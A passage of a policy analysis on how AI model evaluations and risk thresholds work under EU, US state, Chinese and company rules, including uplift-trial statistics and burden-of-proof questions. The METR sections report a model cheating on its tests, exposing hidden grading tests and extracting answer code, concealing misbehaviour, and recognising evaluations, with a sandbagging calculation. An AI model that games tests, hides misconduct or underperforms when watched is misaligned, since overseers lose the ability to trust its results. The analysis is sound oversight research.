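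The EU and the states also differ in who sees the results. In the EU, the regulator receives detailed results, while a signatory has to publish a summary only insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The states require a public summary in every case, but the transparency duty does not give officials the underlying test data, so an official in Illinois will find it harder to check a summary than an official in Brussels will.

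### Who decides what the open words mean

Much of the discretion comes from a few words, and the company is the first to interpret each of them.

| Wording | Where it appears | First decision | Who can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Standardised protocols" | Article 55 | Provider, often guided by the Code | Standards bodies by adopting a standard; the Commission; the EU's Court of Justice |
| "State of the art" | Article 55 and the Code | Provider, which must be able to justify its choice | The Commission; the Court of Justice |
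| "Appropriate" | The Code | Signatory | The AI Office; the Court of Justice if the dispute concerns the Act |
| How the developer "approaches" assessment | California, New York, Illinois | Developer, in its framework | State officials and courts, but without a prescribed test to apply |

The Code's definitions refer to one another. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, by whatever method. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as among the best for assessing or reducing risk. A handful of companies can therefore influence the standard that applies to them. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and lies beyond best practice. This definition limits the companies' influence, because academics and public institutes also publish methods. Signatories must be able to show the AI Office why they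 chose a particular method, so the regulator at least has a written argument to examine.

A technical standard could replace some of this discretion. The European standards organisations draft harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code until such a standard exists. The standards organisations have been working mainly from a 2023 request that covers high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, but not the duties on general-purpose models. A harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models will therefore probably not be ready for some time.

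Some early guidance on evaluations exists. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may improve validity and reproducibility, from the design of a test to its documentation. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has published a best-practice document on automated evaluations, which mostly test capability. It covers multiple-choice tests and open-ended tasks, but not how evaluators should build their own evaluations. A regulator could already ask a company why it departed from the practices in such documents. Neither document establishes which tests are good enough for a given risk.

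Until a standard exists, guidance from the AI Office is the quickest way to narrow the terms. The Code's drafters asked the Office to keep supplying it as the technology changes. In the three states, either the legislature would have to narrow the terms, or developers would have to agree on an industry standard and write it into their frameworks.

### One model, three results

Evaluations would still require judgement under more detailed rules on method, as a test from June 2026 shows. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without its usual guardrails, and to the model's raw written reasoning.

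METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The model attempted more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's method fits a curve to the results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

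p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's probability of success, β is how steeply that probability falls as t increases, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

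| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks are reliable |

Each choice has a reasonable defence. METR normally counts cheating as failure, because a model that cheats has not done the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and then this rule understates its ability. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating avoids having to guess, but it also removes all the data on several long tasks, which determine where the curve falls to one half. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If cheating counts as success, the model passes so many long tasks that the curve falls to one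 half only at a task length far beyond the longest in the test.

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under the other two. The company, the regulator and a court could agree on everything the model did and still disagree on whether the law applied. A drafter could settle the scoring rule in advance, but would have to foresee how future models might cheat. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

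METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator could use that conclusion, but it is an expert opinion based on several sources, including the developer, rather than a test score. METR warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

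### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its own situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets into evaluations and real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one random transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well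 do better. The study shows that models can recognise many tests when asked to, but it does not show that they behave differently as a result.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was reassured that it did so fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR could become more concerned, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A law that treats fewer observed violations as proof of a safer model would not account for the possibility that the model has learned to avoid detection.

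### From the test to real use

A test can also measure a model accurately and still mislead about its effects. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain, who had to work out what was wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used any sources they liked. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the control group.

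The models in that experiment are now old, and ordinary people with a medical complaint differ from a determined attacker who has months to practise. This makes the size of the gap a poor guide to how much a current model would help someone build a weapon. The study does show why a knowledge test cannot replace an uplift study. Testing the model alone greatly overstated what its users could achieve, whereas weak elicitation makes a test understate what a model can do. A regulator who knows only the score cannot tell which error is larger, so adjusting every score by a fixed amount would not solve the problem.

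### What an imperfect test is good for

Defenders of evaluation can reply that an imprecise test can still find something dangerous. If testers watch a model break into a well-protected network without help, they know that it can do so under those conditions, even if they have no exact score or theory of how the model works. METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon reliably, but it found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, which is useful to anyone who plans to let the model work unsupervised.

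This reply is convincing for bad results and much less so for clean ones. Suppose there is a probability d that a model has a dangerous capability. A test detects the capability with probability s when it is present and gives a false alarm with probability f when it is not. After a clean result, the probability that the model is dangerous is:

d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

In an invented case, d is 10 percent, s is 70 percent and f is 5 percent. A bad result raises the probability of danger from 10 to 61 percent, and a clean result lowers it to 3.4 percent. If the model recognises the test and hides its ability half the time, s falls to 35 percent. A bad result then still raises the probability to 44 percent, but a clean result lowers it only to about 7 percent. Sandbagging therefore removes most of the reassurance a clean result provides, but a bad result still gives a regulator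 good reason to act.

The reply therefore supports laws that use a bad result to trigger further steps, such as more testing, a report to the regulator or temporary safeguards while experts investigate. A false alarm would take some of the developer's time and money, but this is usually a small loss compared with missing a danger. The reply also supports comparing two versions of a model under the same protocol, as long as the newer version is not simply better at recognising tests.

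There is little support for a law that treats a low score as proof of safety or as grounds for an exemption. The EU relies on low scores in two cases: when a provider contests the presumption of systemic risk, and when a signatory claims that a model is similarly safe. In both cases the company benefits from a low score and usually runs the test itself. The AI Office should therefore ask for evidence of how the company tried to elicit the model's capabilities before accepting such a score, including the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the records of individual runs.

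An automatic ban on models that miss a fixed pass mark is also hard to defend on present evidence, because a reasonable change in the scoring rule can shift a result by a factor of more than 20. A regulator can still restrict a model after a bad result, but it should consider how the testers obtained that result and whether other evidence supports it.

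## How much risk counts as too much

A regulator with a reliable test result still needs a limit to compare it with. For AI models, legislators can base that limit on how much harm a model might do, how likely that harm is, or what the model is capable of.

### Harm, probability and capability

A law meant to prevent an engineered epidemic could set its threshold as a level of harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. It could also use a probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an incident of that size. Or it could use a capability, such as guiding a beginner through the production of a virus, as a stand-in for the other two.

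A threshold based only on the size of a harm cannot rank risks, because it leaves out probability. If one model has a 1 in 10 chance of contributing to an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000, the expected deaths are four and one. Only the attack would exceed a threshold of 50 deaths. Legislators may have good reasons to worry more about the larger event, but the threshold does not specify how unlikely that event must be before a developer can release the model.

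Some industries express risk limits as probabilities. Aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support this figure with decades of records on how often each component fails. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks, and attackers, unlike components, change their methods when a defence works.

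A simplified model of a weapons risk shows which numbers a probability limit would need:

added incidents per year = N × p × (U − 1)

The number of incidents a model adds each year depends on how many groups attempt an attack, the chance that each would succeed without the model, and the uplift, which is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. If ten groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance and the uplift is 1.5, the model adds 0.005 incidents a year, or one every 200 years. With 100 groups, it adds one every 20 years. An evaluation of the model can help to estimate the uplift, but not the number of groups or their chance of success without the model.

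US state legislators have set a numerical threshold for harm, which requires only political agreement, and described its probability with an adjective such as "material" or "unreasonable". They leave capability thresholds to developers because a list of dangerous capabilities requires technical expertise and soon goes out of date. Testers can observe a model's capabilities before release, but not the harm it will cause or the probability of that harm, so whoever defines the capability thresholds decides most cases in practice.

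### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois all set the level of harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The amended text of the RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate (2026), lists the same routes to that harm as the Illinois law: weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and loss of control. It covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a model the public never sees can still pose a catastrophic risk under the Act.

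The single-incident condition narrows the definition. If a model acting without oversight stole $5 million from each of 300 companies, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that no single theft came near the threshold. A court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident.

The definition also has three exclusions:

- **Information that is already public.** The public source cannot be another foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model, so a developer cannot rely on this exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.
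- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** This would cover, for example, a lawful military use of a model.
- **Combination with other software.** A risk does not count if the model worked alongside other software and did not materially contribute to the harm.

No state sets a probability at which a risk counts. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which one careful developer could read as one chance in 100 and another as one in 100,000. The definition mainly determines what a developer must write about. If a large developer in New York concluded that a model posed such a risk, the amended Act would still let it release the model, provided its framework allowed this and it reported the finding honestly. The developer might still face claims under other laws.

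### New York's abandoned release bar

The first version of New York's act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), went further by barring large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk ...". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

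The ban on deployment covered the developer's own use of a model as well as public releases, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. If a criminal used the model to cause harm, the developer was answerable only if its own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the criminal's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Before deployment, the developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place and, where reasonably possible, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

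The word "unreasonable" brought in probability without a number. American courts know it from negligence cases, where one influential test compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. A defendant who skips the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

If a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $100,000, and a safeguard that removes the risk for $50,000 is worth its cost. Judges have applied standards of this kind for generations, which is a fair argument for using this one. But they usually apply them after an accident, when they know what went wrong. A judge deciding whether to stop a release would have had to estimate the probability of harm before any accident, from the same limited evidence as everyone else.

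In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, DLA Piper lawyer Michael Atleson called the safeguard and release duties "fundamentally different" from duties that only require a company to describe its risks. New York enacted the first version of the act in December 2025, but lawmakers had already agreed to amend it. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that the Senate passed the replacement by 58 votes to 1 in January and that it became law on 27 March. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the replacement removed the bar on release. The law instead requires a published framework and a transparency report, and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

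The amendment also lowered New York's casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, the same as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) had listed this difference among the remaining conflicts between the two laws. New York's definition of the danger is now broader, since it requires fewer casualties and includes loss of control as a route, but developers no longer have a duty to avoid that danger. They can follow the amended law with more certainty, but the amendment removed the only rule in the three states that made a release depend on how dangerous the model is. In the United States, such a rule is now found mainly in proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act and the harm test in Anthropic's draft bill.

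### The acceptance decision in the EU Code

The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear what that means in practice. The Code of Practice sets out a procedure in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The signatory identifies the risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

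The signatory writes the criteria for that decision into its own framework in advance. In practice it has to do the following:

1. It defines tiers for each systemic risk, mostly as levels of capability, and justifies them. Levels that companies already use, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, can serve this purpose.
2. It describes in outline the safeguards that a model will need at each tier.
3. It estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the signatory must explain its assumptions.
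4. It compares the model with the criteria and adds a safety margin for uncertainty, for example because the testers may not have elicited everything the model can do.
5. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Each signatory chooses the size of its safety margin. The Code sets no minimum, but the signatory must justify its figure to the AI Office. For example, a company might set a tier at a score of 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If it believes that better prompting could add ten points, it should treat the model as having reached the tier once it scores 50 percent. A company with more confidence in its testers could use a margin of two points and act at 58 percent.

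In the Future of Life Institute's edition, Commitment 4 covers development and use as well as release, so an unacceptable result can stop a company from continuing to train a model or using it internally. The framework must also explain whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, though a company can answer that they have no influence.

A signatory can change its criteria, but it must give each update a version number and log what changed and why. A company whose new model is about to reach a tier could therefore move the tier, though it would leave a written record for the AI Office. That record restrains a company that wants to keep the regulator's trust, but less than a limit the company cannot move would.

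METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, with a section on risk acceptance and placeholders for companies to fill in. A shared template makes frameworks easier to compare, but their limits can still differ. Two signatories could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence while both following the Code.

The Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks that no one can fully assess from the available data. The AI Office could cite it against a company that treats missing evidence as a sign of safety. The office would still have to argue from a general principle, because the Code sets no maximum level of risk.

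### China's pass rates

China has written numerical limits into a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and is aimed mainly at those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

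At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 types of risk. These include incitement to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, several kinds of discrimination, breaches of intellectual property and privacy, and, for services such as medical advice, serious factual errors. The assessment method in the standard's appendix has several parts:

- Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and automated tools check the answers to at least 1,000. Each check must reach 90 percent.
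- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of legitimate questions. Each of the two refusal samples has at least 300 questions.

The model's output counts as "compliant" only if the service meets all these figures and some further conditions, such as correct labelling of generated images. Otherwise it is "non-compliant".

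Sampling error can change the result for services near the limit. If the questions are independent draws, a model that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time has about a 17 percent chance of passing one check of 1,000 questions, and a model at 91 percent has about a 12 percent chance of failing.

The average can also hide a complete failure in one category. A provider's question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each type of political or discriminatory content. A model that failed all 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism and no others would still answer 97.5 percent of a 2,000-question bank acceptably. It could also pass the refusal test, because only 20 of that test's 500 questions need to cover the same topic.

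Providers build the question banks themselves and update them at least monthly. They are also expected to run the assessment, as they were under the standard's February 2024 predecessor, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Regulators and third-party evaluators can use the current standard as a reference for their own tests.

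A non-compliant result does not automatically block a launch. The standard is only recommended, as the letters GB/T indicate, and its assessment method sets no consequence for failing. A failed test matters in practice because of China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which require providers of services that can shape public opinion to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The standard's introduction lists filing and registration among its uses. A provider that scored 85 percent would therefore have a poor case for registration, and would probably have to improve the model or its filters and test again before launch. CSET writes in the introduction to its translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they release new models.

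A pass rate works for harms that are frequent, individually small and easy to recognise in an answer. It would be nearly useless for catastrophic risks, because a model that produced working instructions for a weapon once in 1,000 answers would score 99.9 percent. The list of 31 risks has no entry for help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

| Text | Harm | Probability | Capability or test score |
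|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer sets thresholds |
| New York's first RAISE text | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | "Unreasonable" | The developer describes its tests |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | The signatory sets tiers and a safety margin |
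| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | 31 types of risk, with no measure of severity | No figure | 90 percent of sampled answers acceptable, plus two refusal rates |

### A trial on both sides of a limit

A legislature that wanted a numerical limit for a catastrophic risk might choose uplift, since researchers can measure it in an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

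The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use language models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance.

Four people in the first group (5.2 percent) and five in the second (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to conclude much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

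They therefore ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, pooling the results of all five tasks. The estimated uplift on a typical task of this kind was 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true effect lies between reducing success by about a quarter and multiplying it by about 2.6.

Now take an invented law that sets the limit at an uplift of 1.5. The estimate is below the limit, but much of the interval is above it. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the interval is 0.331 and its standard deviation 0.322, both in natural logarithms. The probability that the true uplift exceeds the limit is then:

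P(U > 1.5) ≈ 1 − Φ((ln 1.5 − 0.331) / 0.322) ≈ 0.41

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As a check, the same approximation gives an 85 percent chance that the models helped at all, close to the 85.5 percent that Hong and colleagues report.

The outcome under the invented law depends on who has to prove the case, and how firmly:

| Who must prove what | At 95 percent certainty | If "more likely than not" is enough |
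|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show that uplift is above 1.5 | The regulator fails, so the company can release the model | The regulator fails, so the company can release the model |
| The developer must show that uplift is below 1.5 | The developer fails, so the company must withhold the model | The developer succeeds, so the company can release the model |

If the law requires 95 percent certainty, the same data can lead to a release or a ban, depending on who has the burden of proof. A developer with that burden could meet the standard only if the limit were about 2.4 or higher. If the standard is only "more likely than not", the burden makes no difference here, because the data make an uplift below 1.5 slightly more likely than one above it.

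A larger trial would narrow the interval, at considerable cost. To detect an increase from 6.6 to 9.9 percent, which is an uplift of 1.5 on the internet group's result, the usual formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. This gives about 1,100 people per group, roughly 14 times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

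The law would also have to specify the task. In the same statistical model, the estimated uplift on the three core tasks was 1.32. On one of them, keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, 68.8 percent of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the other group. The group with language models also got further in 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, so a critic could cite the steps while a company cited the core tasks.

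The figures describe models from mid-2025, and better models and more practised users could raise them. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. For a regulator deciding about a model released in late 2026, the range of possible values would be wider than the published interval.

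### Who should bear the burden of proof

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, contrasts two positions on who has to show whether a model is safe. Luca Righetti, who later became a senior author of the biology trial, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. He recommends tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" before they proceed.

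The best argument for Miotti and Wasil's position is about incentives. A small trial gives a wide interval, which favours the side without the burden of proof. If the regulator has the burden, a developer gains from running small trials or none, and the regulator may lack the access or money to run better ones. If the developer has the burden, it has a reason to pay for the extra 2,000 participants, because it wants to sell the model. Drug regulation puts the burden on manufacturers, and they do run large trials.

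Opponents can answer that a drug company tests for known kinds of side effect in a defined group of patients, whereas a general-purpose model has an open-ended set of uses. Scholefield and colleagues cite a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A developer that had to prove safety to a high standard for every conceivable catastrophe could probably not release any capable model. Supporters of a law with that effect should defend it as a moratorium.

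Righetti also thinks that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This is true of easy tests, such as a biology quiz, but the reverse is true of demanding ones. A model that has guided novices to a working virus is clearly dangerous, while one that fails may have done so only because the novices asked the wrong questions.

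A workable compromise would shift the burden of proof as evidence emerges. The regulator would first have to show a credible warning sign, such as a high score on a demanding benchmark or a marked increase in the number of steps that novices complete. The developer would then have to show, for that risk alone, that its safeguards keep the danger below the limit. Nobody would have to prove that a model is safe in general, and the expensive work would still fall to the developer, which has the best access to the model.

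Current texts assign the burden of proof differently, often implicitly. To enforce New York's release bar, the attorney general would have had to bring a civil case and, as plaintiffs normally must, show that the claim was more likely than not to be true. With evidence like that of the biology trial, and a limit of 1.5, the state would have lost. The EU Code asks signatories to determine that the risks are acceptable before they proceed. This resembles a burden on the developer, but the developer is also the first to judge whether it has been met. Chinese providers have to show that they have passed. The frontier laws in California and, as amended, New York attach no such condition to a release, so the question of who bears the burden does not arise.

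### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds

Researchers disagree about whether companies and regulators should base decisions on estimated risk or on a model's capabilities. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled because they directly address what society wants to avoid. Such a threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

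A risk threshold also accounts for safeguards. A model poses less risk when a company offers it through a monitored service than when it is a free download, although its capabilities are the same. Officials can also compare a risk threshold with the level of risk society already accepts from dams or chemical plants.

Koessler and colleagues think the main weakness of risk thresholds is that the risks are hard to estimate reliably. In the formula for added incidents, tenfold errors in the same direction in both N and p change the result by a factor of 100, and a company that wants to release a model can choose the more convenient assumptions. Defenders of risk thresholds reply that capability thresholds depend on the same guesses but leave them unstated. Someone who sets a limit at "can help a novice make a virus" has already assumed that enough novices will try. The defenders are right about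 this, but stating the guesses doesn't make them more accurate.

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because testers can check them before release and engineers can prepare safeguards for them in advance. The first objection is that capability is only part of the risk. The models in the biology trial did well on biology benchmarks, yet they gave their users no measurable advantage in completing the core tasks. Risk also depends on conditions outside the model. If DNA suppliers screened every order, the same capability would be less dangerous, but a fixed capability threshold would not reflect that. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil add that nobody can foresee every harmful scenario, or every capability that might lead to one.

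Some treaty proposals avoid both problems by setting the limit in training compute. Tolga Bilge's draft would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors could enforce this without estimating risk, and nobody would have to prove a model safe or dangerous. But compute is just as imperfect a guide to danger in a ban as in a coverage threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review also start regulating at very different points, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, which suggests that using compute does not settle how much risk is too much.

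Koessler and colleagues recommend a combination in which companies first define an acceptable level of risk and use it to help set capability thresholds. With the formula for added incidents, the highest acceptable uplift is:

U = 1 + r / (N × p)

Here r is the number of added incidents per year that society will tolerate. If r is 0.002, or one in 500 years, and each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model, then the limit is 3 for one group, 1.2 for ten groups and 1.02 for 100. The biology trial's estimate of 1.42 would be acceptable if there were one group, but too high if there were ten or 100. The limit therefore depends on an estimate of how many people want to commit mass murder, which intelligence agencies are better placed to make than AI developers. It also depends on r, which only a political body can legitimately choose. Koessler and colleagues likewise think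 regulators are the most appropriate bodies to set risk thresholds in the long run.

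## Thresholds that developers set for themselves

California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI frameworks that turn a company's promises into legal duties, but the company decides what to promise and can change its promises later.

### How SB 53 binds a developer to its framework

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law, lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. These include the developer's thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

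None of these clauses sets a minimum, so a developer could place its first threshold far beyond what its models can do and not have to add extra safeguards for years.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

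The 30-day period leaves unclear whether a developer can act on a change to its framework before publishing it. Suppose a developer drops a safeguard on 1 March, releases a model without it on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The developer could argue that it met the deadline. The attorney general could reply that the law requires compliance with a published framework, and that the only one published on 2 March still required the safeguard. The developer would also find it hard to conceal the change until 30 March, because its transparency report, due by the release date, would have to summarise the steps it took to follow its framework.

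SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the prohibition also covers statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for smaller ones that break this rule. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exception while the bill was pending, according to the California Assembly analysis.

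Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Officials have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and their own suspicions. The law protects employees who report violations only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

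Apart from the Illinois audit, New York and Illinois differ from California in smaller ways, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) sets out. Illinois adopted California's whistleblower protections, while New York's act has none. New York and Illinois both allow higher penalties for repeat violations. New York's act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. In Illinois, a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a model without a current disclosure statement on file with a state agency.

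### The thresholds at three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set their thresholds mainly in terms of capability, but they divide the scale differently.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also promises them during development, because such a model could be dangerous before release.

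Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and use it. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to creating new weapons. At CB-2, Anthropic has in mind harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

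Anthropic's AI research threshold has two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if research automation is a plausible main cause. If models normally improve by a factor g in one year, a doubled pace means that they improve in one year by as much as they normally would in two:

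g × g = g²

In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much compute each year and make three times better use of it, so g is 9. Doubling the pace would mean a factor of 81 in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of that. To apply the test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without automated research, which nobody can observe.

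Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

| Company and threshold | What the model could do | What the company promises |
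|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training to obtain and use a known type of weapon | Filters on dangerous requests, controls on access, security measures and continual testing |
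| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace scarce specialists in creating a new weapon | Equally strong protections for a wider set of uses, and warnings to policymakers about specific threats |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace its research staff or double the pace of progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and reports reviewed by outsiders |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards | Security measures, and an internal review of the safety case before general release |

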